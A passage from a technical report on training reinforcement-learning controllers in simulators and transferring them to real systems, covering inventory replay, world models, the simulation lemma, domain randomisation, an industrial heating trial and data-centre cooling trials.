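| Sensor noise | Random errors of constant size | The policy fails when light or motion changes the errors |

### Discrete-event and agent-based models

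In a factory, the important changes often happen at particular moments, such as when a job arrives or a machine breaks down. A discrete-event model takes the arrival times of jobs, the processing and repair times of machines, and the rules for sending jobs from one machine to another. The program keeps a list of upcoming events, jumps to the next one, updates the queues and adds any events that follow from it. It outputs a record of waiting times, stock levels and finished jobs.

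A typical mistake is to match the real system's average times but not how much they vary. Suppose a job arrives every 60 minutes and a machine needs 54 minutes for each. If both times are perfectly regular, no job ever waits. If both follow exponential distributions with the same averages, as in standard queueing theory, a job waits 8.1 hours on average before the machine starts on it. A scheduling policy trained in a simulator with regular times would learn to keep no spare capacity.

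Agent-based models give each customer, supplier or driver a set of rules. At each step, every simulated participant observes its surroundings and acts, and together their actions produce an overall pattern, such as a traffic jam or a shortage. The weak point is the rules, which may not match how real participants behave. Suppose the simulated suppliers divide scarce goods in proportion to the size of each order. A purchasing policy trained with them will learn to order three times what it needs and cancel the rest, but a real supplier would soon notice the cancellations. A model that matches past sales can still contain such errors, because different rules can produce the same sales history but different responses to a new policy.

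### Replaying historical records

A retailer can avoid modelling its customers by replaying past demand. Suppose customers wanted 50 units of a product in a week when the retailer held 80. To test a policy that would have held 60, the simulator subtracts the same 50, which leaves 10 units in stock instead of 30.

This works only if the stock decision would not have changed demand. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, used this approach to train ordering policies at Amazon. They treat demand, prices, purchase costs and delivery times as outside the policy's control. The program takes these from records or from forecasts based on them, and calculates only the stock level and the reward:

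$$R_t = p_t\min(D_t, I_t) - c_t a_t$$

$D_t$ is demand, $I_t$ is the stock available that week, $a_t$ is the quantity ordered, and $p_t$ and $c_t$ are the selling price and purchase cost. Because the policy doesn't affect demand, developers can test any number of policies on the same history.

Stock-outs complicate this because sales records show the smaller of demand and stock. If all 10 units sell by Wednesday, recorded sales stay at 10 no matter how many customers come on Thursday. A policy trained on raw sales would order too little, causing more stock-outs and even lower recorded sales. Madeka and colleagues correct for this with page views. If 5% of visits to a product's page lead to a purchase when it is in stock, and the page gets 100 visits after it sells out, the program adds five units to estimated demand. This assumes that those visits would have led to purchases at the usual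 rate, which may be too high if some are from the same people checking again.

Madeka and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of replay. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference between a policy's true return $J$ and its replayed return $\tilde{J}$ satisfies

$$|J-\tilde{J}| \le T(R^{\max}-R^{\min})\left(\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\Theta|/\delta)}{2N}}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, $R^{\max}-R^{\min}$ is the range of possible rewards, $|\Theta|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $N$ is the number of products. $\epsilon$ measures the error in filling in missing data, such as demand during stock-outs. Quadrupling the number of products halves the square-root term but leaves $\epsilon$ unchanged, so more data doesn't remove the error from a biased correction. The proof also assumes that products are independent, although a recession or a busy Christmas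 affects many at once.

The researchers used weekly data on 80,000 products, with 104 weeks for training and the last 19 for testing. They scored each policy as a percentage of what a policy with perfect knowledge of the future would earn. When all policies started from the same stock levels, set by a standard ordering formula, the best learned policy scored 79.3% and the formula scored 65.5%. An improved version of the formula scored 74.3%, so reinforcement learning wasn't needed for much of the gain.

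A live randomised trial then compared the learned policy with the existing ordering system on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. The learned policy cut inventory by 12%, give or take 6 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in revenue.

The replay had left out several facts about suppliers. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* that one order may arrive in several shipments, suppliers may send only part of it, and ordering systems round quantities to fit minimum orders. They trained a neural network on past purchase orders to predict these arrivals and added it to the replay. In the improved simulator, a policy trained with the old arrival model beat a conventional baseline by 9.6%, and one trained with the new model beat it by 17.8%.

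Two more live trials, each covering thousands of products for several months, tested policies trained with the new arrival model. Reward was 3.5% and 2.7% higher than under the existing system. These gains were much smaller than the simulated one, though the simulated and live comparisons used different periods and possibly different baselines. Andaz and colleagues also checked whether the arrival model became less accurate when the learned policy placed the orders, a check that Meta's published validation lacks, and found almost no significant difference.

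Alibaba uses replay on a larger scale. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned policy has managed stock for all products that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall shopping site since October 2025, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The simulator uses fixed delivery times, and the paper warns that a policy trained this way may hold too little stock if real delivery times vary widely. It argues that easier training outweighs this loss of realism. In April 2025, the policy cut the average time that stock sat unsold by one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, without a noticeable change in stock-outs. Alibaba estimated these reductions by comparing real results with a simulation of the old system, so an error in the simulation would also distort the reported benefit.

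Replaying past records stops working when a new policy's actions would have changed other parts of those records. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives the example of a retailer with warehouses in New York and Los Angeles. If a new policy leaves the Los Angeles warehouse empty, New York has to fill California orders and its own stock falls faster. Past records show only which warehouse filled each order under the old stock levels, so the retailer needs a model that predicts which warehouse would fill each order under the new ones.

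### Learned world models

A world model learns the consequences of actions from data. For a car or robot, it takes recent camera images and the policy's next action, and predicts the images that should follow. The policy chooses its next action from those predicted images, and the world model uses them to predict the next ones. The typical error is a prediction that looks realistic but is physically wrong.

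*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system that generates camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers) for Waymo's driverless cars. The company built it by adapting Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the car's route, the other traffic or the weather, and create events that the cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reported that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Simulations of rare events are the hardest to validate, because there may be no real recording to compare them with.

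Other developers have published measurements. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared the plans a driving policy made from real images with those it made from generated versions of the same images. The endpoints of the four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop matched in 99.0% of frames. This is good evidence about image quality, but weaker evidence about what happens after the policy leaves the recorded route. In addition, the other road users in this simulator follow their recorded paths, so they don't react to the policy.

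*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) checked a world model against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In eight-second simulations of familiar tasks, the model ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies over 540 evaluations. That world model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so the test didn't show how a policy would respond to mistakes in the generated images.

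Some evidence comes only from simulation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports safer driving after training, but its 1,000 test scenes ran in the same kind of learned simulator used for training. *X-World 1.6* (2026) mentions real roads, but reports only that the company's own testers saw qualitative improvements there.

Errors tend to grow over long predictions because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose every step adds 1 centimetre of error to a car's position and multiplies the existing error by 1.2. After 10 steps the error is 26 centimetres, and after 30 it is almost 12 metres. If each step instead multiplies the error by 0.8, the total never exceeds 5 centimetres. Long predictions are therefore safer for systems that settle after a disturbance, such as a cooling tank, than for a car approaching a junction.

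*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) measured this growth in a driving model by running the same actions in the real environment and the world model. The average error in predicted reward rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. *HelloWorld* (2026) explains that the problem gets worse when a policy drives inside a world model. The policy acts on generated images and the model predicts from its own earlier output, so both move further from the recorded data as the simulation continues.

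### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training favors whatever actions earn the highest simulated return, including those that work only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose the boiler's simulator subtracts the factory's demand from the heat in the tank and resets any negative result to zero before checking for a shortage. With 0.5 MWh in the tank and a demand of 3 MWh, the factory receives 2.5 MWh that never existed, worth €300 at the morning price. A policy can exploit this bug without understanding it, because leaving the boiler off earns a higher reward and training makes that choice more likely.

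Even random simulator errors can make the best-looking policy seem better than it is. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true return of 100, and the simulator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 to each. The top policy will score about 116, because choosing the highest score favours overestimates, as in offline Q-learning.

World models can also be too pessimistic. The *Dreamer-SAC* world model predicted too many collisions and other severe failures, which could make a policy overly cautious. Training steers a policy away from situations where the model is too pessimistic and towards those where it is too optimistic. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier robot world models often showed failed grasps as successes. Additional training reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the researchers measured this against a conventional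 simulator instead of real robots.

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained on a world model's predictions learned to exploit an error in them. The model could predict that a cube would attach itself to a robot arm that had missed it. The researchers ran the planner in the test environment, which was also a simulation, and used the planner's failures to retrain first the world model and then the planner. On harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83% to 89% with one world model and from 67% to 85% with another.

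*PlayWorld* (2026) reports that some policies improved inside a world model while their success on real robots fell. It recommends stopping training when real trials stop improving, or keeping the policy close to its original behaviour. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead scores how likely each of the world model's predictions is to be false, and uses that score to limit the prediction's influence on training. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also recommends restricting training to situations that the model's data supports, but cautions that passing a check for this support doesn't prove that the policy will do better in reality.

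Engineers can also find a simulator's faults by training policies to exploit them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies to exploit their world model, ran them on a real humanoid robot and added the resulting data to the model's training set. They needed seven rounds of this for one task, lifting a box by its handle, and those rounds supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of data used to train the final model. Each round corrects only the errors that the latest policies exploited, and a policy trained in the corrected model may exploit others.

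## Moving a policy from simulation to the real system

A policy that saves money in a simulator may save less on the real plant, or nothing. The performance gap is the size of that difference. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues define it as the absolute difference between the returns one policy earns in the two settings:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments, while the performance gap is the difference in how well a particular policy performs in each. If a boiler policy never uses the heat storage tank, errors in simulating the tank don't affect it, so its performance gap can be zero even when the reality gap is large. An operator can use the performance gap to judge how far to trust a policy's simulated score, but a policy with a small gap can still be bad. For example, one that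 leaves the boiler off all winter fails equally in simulation and on the real system.

### How small errors can add up

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, gives an upper bound on the gap between a policy's performance in the simulator and on the real system, based on the simulator's error at each step. This error is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event in the simulator and in the real system. If the chance of a breakdown in the next hour is zero in the simulator and 1% in reality, the total variation is at least 0.01.

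Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the simulator calculates them correctly, and its transition error is at most $\delta$ in every state. Then

$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\delta R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At worst, an error sends the plant to a state with no future reward instead of the best state, which loses at most $R/(1-\gamma)$, the highest return possible from there on. This happens with probability at most $\delta$, one step in the future, so one step's error reduces the expected return by at most $\gamma\delta R/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up the discounted losses from every step multiplies this bound by a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

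With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, the highest possible return is 100. Under the formula, the difference can be as large as 99 with an error of $\delta = 0.01$, and 9.9 with $\delta = 0.001$.

The figure of 99 is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the simulator misplace another 1% of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They derive the exact worst case:

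$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

This gives 49.7 for $\delta = 0.01$ and 9.0 for $\delta = 0.001$. Suppose a machine earns 1 every hour forever in the simulator, for a return of 100. If the real machine has a 1% chance each hour of breaking down for good, its expected return falls to 50.3, a loss equal to the 49.7 limit. A one-day trial would probably miss the problem, since the machine has a 79% chance of running for 24 hours without a breakdown.

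Lobel and Parr show that the real return of a policy chosen in the simulator can fall short of the best possible by up to twice the bound, or about 18 points out of 100 when $\delta$ is 0.001. The factor of two arises because the simulator may overestimate the chosen policy's return and underestimate the best policy's.

### Why real transfer often does better

The lemma applies the largest error to every state, including states the policy never visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the simulator, but its constant is twice as large. If the simulator has an error of 0.1 in states that make up 0.1% of those visits and is exact elsewhere, the average error is 0.0001, which allows a difference of about 2 points out of 100. Lobel and Parr's formula, using the largest error, would allow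 a difference of 91 points.

Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the simulator predicts with certainty that the tank will reach 70.0 °C and it reaches 70.1 °C, the total variation is 1, the highest possible value. For systems without randomness, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound based on distance instead. When the reward function is correct, the bound has the form

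$$\frac{\gamma K\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest one-step error in the state, and $K$ is the most the reward can change per unit difference in the state. $L$ is the largest factor by which one step, including the policy's reaction, can multiply an existing difference in the state. For an error of 0.1 °C, a reward that changes by at most 0.01 per degree, $L = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 0.5 out of 100.

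The proof requires $\gamma L$ to be below 1, so disturbances must fade or grow only very slowly. A large tank of water can meet this condition, but a robot hand about to lose its grip doesn't, because a difference of a millimetre determines whether it holds or drops the object.

The worst case also requires the errors to reinforce one another, and in practice many cancel out. Training makes them less likely to cancel out, because it favours actions whose results the simulator overestimates.

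*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better analysis can't shrink the bound much, so developers should change what they train a simulator to get right. Aljalbout and colleagues review supporting experiments in which models that were most accurate near high-return behaviour led to better control than uniformly accurate models.

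### System identification

System identification calibrates a simulator by estimating its unknown parameters from measurements of the real system. This is harder for a robot than for a boiler, because a small difference in starting state soon puts the real and simulated robots in different positions, and onboard sensors often can't measure the full starting state.

*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing distributions. Spot is a four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells for work such as factory inspection. The researchers trained a policy in a simulator with default settings and ran it on the robot through four sequences of commands, five times each. They ran the same sequences in simulation and compared the overall distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and actions with those from the robot, without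 requiring each moment to match.

An optimiser adjusted two parameters for joint friction and six for the torque the motors can deliver at different speeds. It tested ten candidate settings in each of 100 rounds. It estimated friction at 0.180 newton-metres in the knees and 0.008 in the hips, which fits the robot's design because the knees have an extra screw mechanism. The researchers had also measured the communication delay directly and added a 5-millisecond delay to the simulator.

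Spot reached 5.2 m/s on an outdoor track using a policy trained in the corrected simulator. It reached 3.7 m/s using the policy trained without the corrections, and its standard controller reaches 1.6 m/s. With the new policy, the robot also stayed upright on soapy plexiglass, even after a knee hit the ground. The reward weights differed slightly between the two policies, so the corrections may not account for the whole gain. Top speed on a track is weak evidence of how often the robot would fall during a year of factory work.

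System identification can only adjust what the simulator includes. Miller and colleagues left out the limits on how Spot distributes electrical power, and under both policies the real robot swung its legs more slowly than the simulated one. Fitting can also hide a missing mechanism. If the boiler's thermometer reads low and the simulator doesn't model that error, the optimiser may raise the simulated heat loss to match the readings, and the simulator will then be wrong on a colder night.

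### Learned actuator models

An actuator, such as a motor or a valve, turns a command into motion. Real motors have delays that many simulators ignore. They also deliver less torque near their limits, and their built-in control software may alter the command in ways the manufacturer doesn't disclose.

Instead of writing equations for all this, engineers can record commands and the resulting torques and train a neural network to predict the torques from the commands. The simulator then uses the network to convert each of the policy's commands into a torque before calculating the robot's motion. Miller and colleagues say such networks give very good results but require reliable torque measurements. Many robots have no torque sensors, and adding them may mean taking the robot apart. The network can also be wrong outside its training data, for example when a policy commands faster movements than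 the engineers recorded.

A related method trains a network to predict the difference between simulated and measured motion, then adds that prediction to the simulator's output. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how these residual models have been used for the air forces on fast drones and for a soft pneumatic arm, where the usual physics models are too crude for parameter fitting to help.

A good physical model of the motor can make the network unnecessary. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) combines a small set of measured parameters with equations for the electrical and mechanical losses in a common type of electric motor. Policies trained this way, without any randomisation of the simulated dynamics, worked on three main robots and ten others. On ANYmal, a commercial four-legged robot, they cut the cost of transport (energy used divided by weight times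 distance) by 32% compared with existing methods, to 1.27. At that level, a 50 kg robot uses about 620 joules per metre.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation accepts that some parameters will remain unknown and trains the policy in many versions of the simulator. Each version has its own settings $\xi$, such as friction, mass, delay or lighting, and training maximises the average return across them:

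$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

If the real system behaves like one of the versions, the policy has already practised on something similar.

The best-known early example is OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's Cube after training in simulation. Its developers used automatic domain randomisation, which starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy succeeds. They therefore did not have to choose the final ranges by hand, and the early tasks were easy enough to learn. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, randomisation has since contributed to four-legged walking and to drone racing at the level of human champions. Engineers can also randomise timing. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) describes earlier work in which a policy was trained with varying delays, with its own timing as an input,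 and then drove a small physical race car.

A single policy used for every version of a system usually performs worse than one made for the right version. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, using a simulated pendulum whose length varied. Policies that received the true length as an input had an average return of −160, compared with −348 for policies that did not.

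The researchers then tested randomisation on a Franka Emika Panda, a commercial robot arm, which had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. In simulation they varied the box's mass, its friction against the table and the pushing tool, the timing of actions and the measurement noise. They trained three policies with each method. On the real arm, each policy made 60 attempts, five for each combination of three table surfaces and four differently filled boxes.

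Plain randomisation succeeded in 93% of simulated attempts and 69% of real ones. When the box's centre of mass also varied, success fell to 68% in simulation and 32% on the arm. The real boxes weighed between 276 g and 824 g, well within the training range of 100 g to 1 kg, so an unfamiliar weight can't explain the drop. The real friction may have been outside the simulated range, but the researchers couldn't easily measure it.

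Randomisation also can't supply a mechanism that the simulator lacks. If the simulator treats a water tank as evenly mixed, an engineer can vary the tank's volume and insulation without producing a hot layer over cold water. Because training maximises average performance across the randomised versions of the simulator, a policy can score well while failing in the rarest ones. Adversarial training addresses this by training an opponent to find disturbances that make the policy fail, but the opponent can use only the disturbances that the engineers make available.

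### Teacher-student training

A simulator contains information that no real sensor provides, such as the exact friction under a robot's foot. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy uses this privileged information to learn the task quickly. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions from ordinary sensor readings, and only the student runs on the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a walking humanoid whose student policy learned both by copying the teacher and from its own rewards. In a variant, only the critic receives the privileged information, and the policy uses sensor readings throughout.

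Copying fails when the teacher's choice depends on something the student can't infer. Suppose the teacher for a boiler is given the true amount of heat stored in the tank, and chooses 4 megawatts when the tank is nearly empty of heat and zero when it is full. The student has only the thermometer at the top, which can give the same reading in both cases. If the two cases are equally common and training minimises the squared difference from the teacher's action, the student learns to choose 2 megawatts, which is wrong in both. A history of readings may help. Training the student on rewards as well lets it learn a cautious action that the teacher would never need, because the teacher has the true heat.

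The teacher also learns everything from the simulator, so the student inherits any habits that exploit its errors.

### Online adaptation

An adaptive policy estimates the properties of the system while it runs. In rapid motor adaptation, developed for legged robots, one network learns in simulation to condense properties such as friction and load into a few numbers that the policy receives as input. On the real robot, a second network estimates these numbers from recent movements. The weights of the policy and the second network can stay fixed in operation, so engineers can test exactly the software that will run, which is impossible with a policy that keeps learning.

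Iannotta and colleagues compared three ways to train such an estimator. The first trains it to predict the true physical parameters. The second trains it to produce the summary that best helps a separate network predict the next state, and the third trains it to produce the summary that most improves the policy. The table shows average success rates for the box-pushing task.

| Method | Simulated, fixed centre of mass | Real, fixed centre of mass | Simulated, varying centre of mass | Real, varying centre of mass |
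|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation only | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Estimate physical parameters | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Predict the next state | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Improve the policy directly | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

Learning to predict the next state worked best overall, but it still lost 21 percentage points between simulation and reality in the easier task and 30 in the harder one. In the harder task, two of the three adaptive methods had about the same real success rate as randomisation alone and a lower average return, so Iannotta and colleagues go too far in concluding that adaptive policies consistently beat plain randomisation. One of the three training runs for the method that improves the policy directly had failed even in simulation, which lowered that method's average.

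An estimator also needs data before it becomes useful. In the pendulum experiments, estimators that used 10 recent steps often did slightly better than those that used 30. The researchers suggest that policies that needed a longer history had to make important early decisions with incomplete information. A robot that reaches ice may fall before its friction estimate changes. Adaptation is also unreliable outside the range of conditions used in training, where the estimator may give a value from within that range with high confidence.

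### Joint training on simulated and real data

Real data can show a policy what the simulator leaves out, and simulated data can cover situations that would be too rare or dangerous to record. Joint training uses both. If $\beta$ is the weight on real data, the training loss is

$$L = (1-\beta)L_{\text{sim}} + \beta L_{\text{real}}$$

The weight given to each dataset matters because the datasets usually differ greatly in size. With 100,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones, sampling all attempts equally would make real ones only 0.1% of the training data. Raising their share to 20% would repeat each real attempt about 250 times as often as each simulated one, and the policy may memorise the lighting and object positions in those few recordings.

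Aljalbout and colleagues report that joint training has helped robots that work from camera images. In one project, researchers trained a first policy on real recordings and used it to build a teacher in simulation. A student then learned by practicing in simulation and copying the real recordings, which worked better than using simulated data alone. Another method compares the simulator with real data and lowers the estimated value of simulated actions where the two disagree. It resembles conservative offline learning but applies its penalty to the simulator's mistakes.

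The real data has to include the behaviour that matters. Logs from an old controller, for example, can't correct the simulator's predictions for settings that controller never used. Real robot data is also expensive, and some developers avoid it. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trains a camera-guided humanoid entirely on simulated data, placing images of simulated robots and objects over separately rendered backgrounds.

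### How well simulation predicts real trials

Engineers can judge transfer by checking whether simulation ranks policies correctly. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a common measure, the correlation between simulated and real scores across several policies. Correlation doesn't reveal an error that is the same for every policy. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated attempts and 50%, 40% and 30% of real ones, the correlation is 1. Engineers using this simulator would pick the best of the three policies but greatly overestimate its real success rate.

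*RESET* (2026) made a stricter comparison, one attempt at a time. It tested control programs that a language model had improved in simulation, not policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the method would work for either. The programs ran unchanged on four robots and succeeded in 223 of 280 real trials. The three fixed-base robots succeeded in 210 of 240 trials, and the fourth, a Unitree G1 humanoid, succeeded in 13 of 40.

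For each real trial, the researchers reconstructed the objects' positions from the first camera image and ran the same program in simulation. On a two-armed robot called xTrainer, the simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials. But xTrainer succeeded in 91% of its real trials, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate. The result for another robot, ARX LIFT2, is more informative because the outcomes matched in 90% of trials even though the robot succeeded in only 76%.

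These results come from particular machines and tasks. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the technology's maturity varies widely across robotic applications, so success with walking is weak evidence that a robot can learn to handle objects or work near people.

### The ETA Research Factory heating network

Transfer can also fail on a slow thermal plant, even when the simulator is calibrated. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues analyse a trial at the ETA Research Factory, a test site of the Technical University of Darmstadt, in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026). The factory's high-temperature heating network has a gas boiler and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce heat and electricity. It also has a heat store that the controller can charge and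 discharge, and a buffer tank that the controller can't directly control. The water should reach 70 °C during production and 55 °C when the network only heats the building.

The policy made a decision every three minutes. It could turn each of the three heat producers off or run it at one of two temperature settings, and it could charge, discharge or idle the store, for a total of 81 combinations. Its inputs included storage temperatures, current demand and electricity prices, but no forecasts. The engineers trained it with PPO on simulated weeks. The reward combined operating costs with penalties for low temperatures and frequent starts, and a separate rule prevented the policy from stopping a heat and power unit within three hours of starting it. If the buffer tank left its permitted temperature range, the existing rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range.

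The simulator was a detailed physical model that included the plant's own control logic. After calibration, its electricity and gas totals over two days differed from the measured totals by 6% and 5%. Several calibrated parameters ended up at the limits of their permitted ranges. Lademann and colleagues take this as a sign that errors remain in the model or the measurements.

The researchers compared the policy with the rule-based controller for 90 simulated days and three real ones:

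| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: policy | Real: rules | Real: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the real network, it cost 4% more than the rule-based controller, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. Lademann and colleagues describe the policy as operationally stable in both settings, which is a lower standard than supplying heat at the right temperature.

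The policy constantly used the heat store, switching often between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat and power unit. This made the network respond more slowly to disturbances, but the policy didn't take advantage of changing electricity prices. The researchers blame the lack of forecasts, the reward weights and delayed rewards, and a discount factor that gave too little weight to the future. With decisions every three minutes, even a factor of 0.99 per decision would cut the weight of a reward one day ahead to less than 1% of its original value.

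Those explanations account for savings that the policy missed in both settings, but not for the savings it made in simulation and lost on the real plant. Lademann and colleagues point to the simulator as the cause of that loss, but they don't identify the faulty part. It could plausibly be the model of the heat store, because the policy used the store constantly and the researchers say that three temperature sensors can't accurately show how much heat it holds. The calibration check might have missed such a fault. Total energy over two days can be nearly right even if the simulator is too high in some hours and too low in others, and the check didn't cover water temperature, where the policy did worst. The two days also probably didn't include the constant switching that the policy later adopted.

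Three days are too few to settle whether the policy costs more. The difference of 0.3 ct/kWh comes from one short run of each controller, and the tanks held different amounts of heat at the start of each run. The researchers controlled demand and the factory's operating mode and divided costs by energy to make the runs more comparable, but this doesn't show how much the result would vary from one run to the next. Three days also can't cover a full week of demand or a change of season. The temperature shortfall is stronger evidence of a problem because the difference is much larger, but that measurement also needs repeating.

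The 90 simulated days and the three real days also differed in prices, demand and starting temperatures, so the change in results combines these differences with simulator error. The researchers could separate the two by starting the simulator from the measured temperatures and running both controllers through the same three days, much as *RESET* did with its robots. Some of the data for this is public in *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, which contains minute-by-minute demand and prices from August 2024 to December 2025, along with simulated and real results. It also includes runs with model predictive control, a stronger baseline than fixed rules.

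## Learned controllers in plants and data centres

The policy at the ETA Research Factory chose operating modes and temperature settings, and the plant's older control logic applied them. Companies usually fit a learned controller into a plant this way because it leaves the existing equipment and safeguards in place. A few have let a policy move the valves directly.

### Supervisory and direct control

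In supervisory control, the policy chooses set points, which are target values for conventional controllers. A boiler policy might set a tank target of 75 °C, and a PID controller would adjust the heating every second to reach it. The policy can take minutes over each decision because the PID controller handles faster disturbances. Engineers can also restrict the policy to a range of targets, and if they switch it off, the PID controller keeps running with a fixed target. This arrangement gives little protection against a bad target within the range, because the PID controller will reach it as accurately as a good one.

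In direct control, the policy sets the valve position or fan speed itself, as the cooling policy tested by Zhan and colleagues did. This helps where no conventional controller can handle the process, but it removes a layer that could have corrected some of the policy's mistakes.

A policy can also be used only for advice. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes a craft brewery in Kyoto Prefecture where an algorithm worked out a fermentation schedule in a simulator. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule and set the temperatures by hand. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, and the beer met the brewery's quality criteria.

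### Google's data centres

Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind also began with an advisory system, built in 2016, that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. Operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the software adjust the settings itself.

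*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's system for controlling data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The software chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints, and the data centre's local control system checked that action before implementing it. Google called this direct control because operators no longer had to carry out each recommendation.

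The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Google's own staff reported these figures, which come from a before-and-after comparison and so would also include the effects of any other changes, such as new equipment or a mild winter.

The figures date from 2018, so they are a poor guide to how Google cools its data centres today. Researchers also disagree about whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. However, DeepMind's researchers call a very similar algorithm reinforcement learning in their account of two later trials.

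### The Trane trials

Those trials, run with the building-controls company Trane, tested the approach on the chillers of two commercial sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisory system that chose 12 settings every five minutes, including set points and which equipment to run. The system had no simulator. The engineers trained several neural networks on plant data to predict energy use and 24 readings that had to stay within limits, and retrained the networks every day.

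At each step the program compared about 100,000 possible actions. It kept an action only if, for every limited reading,

$$\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma_c$ is how much they disagree, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. If the networks predict a water temperature of 9 °C with a spread of 0.5 °C, and $\alpha$ is 2, the program treats the prediction as 10 °C. It usually then chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for disagreement, and occasionally explored.

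The old rule-based controller had often repeated the same actions, so networks trained on its logs often learned to predict energy use from the state alone. Their predictions were accurate for the logs but useless for choosing between actions. Luo and colleagues found the problem by comparing the networks' predictions for specific changes, such as moving a chiller's set point by 0.5 °F, with what cooling engineers expected.

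The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. This is stronger evidence than Google's earlier figures because both controllers ran under similar conditions and Trane had tuned the rule-based one beforehand.

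The evidence still comes from the companies that built the system. They also corrected the software during the trials, so the results cover more than one version of the controller. The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. Average savings over a full summer might be lower. The 2026 survey describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

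### Meta's airflow pilot

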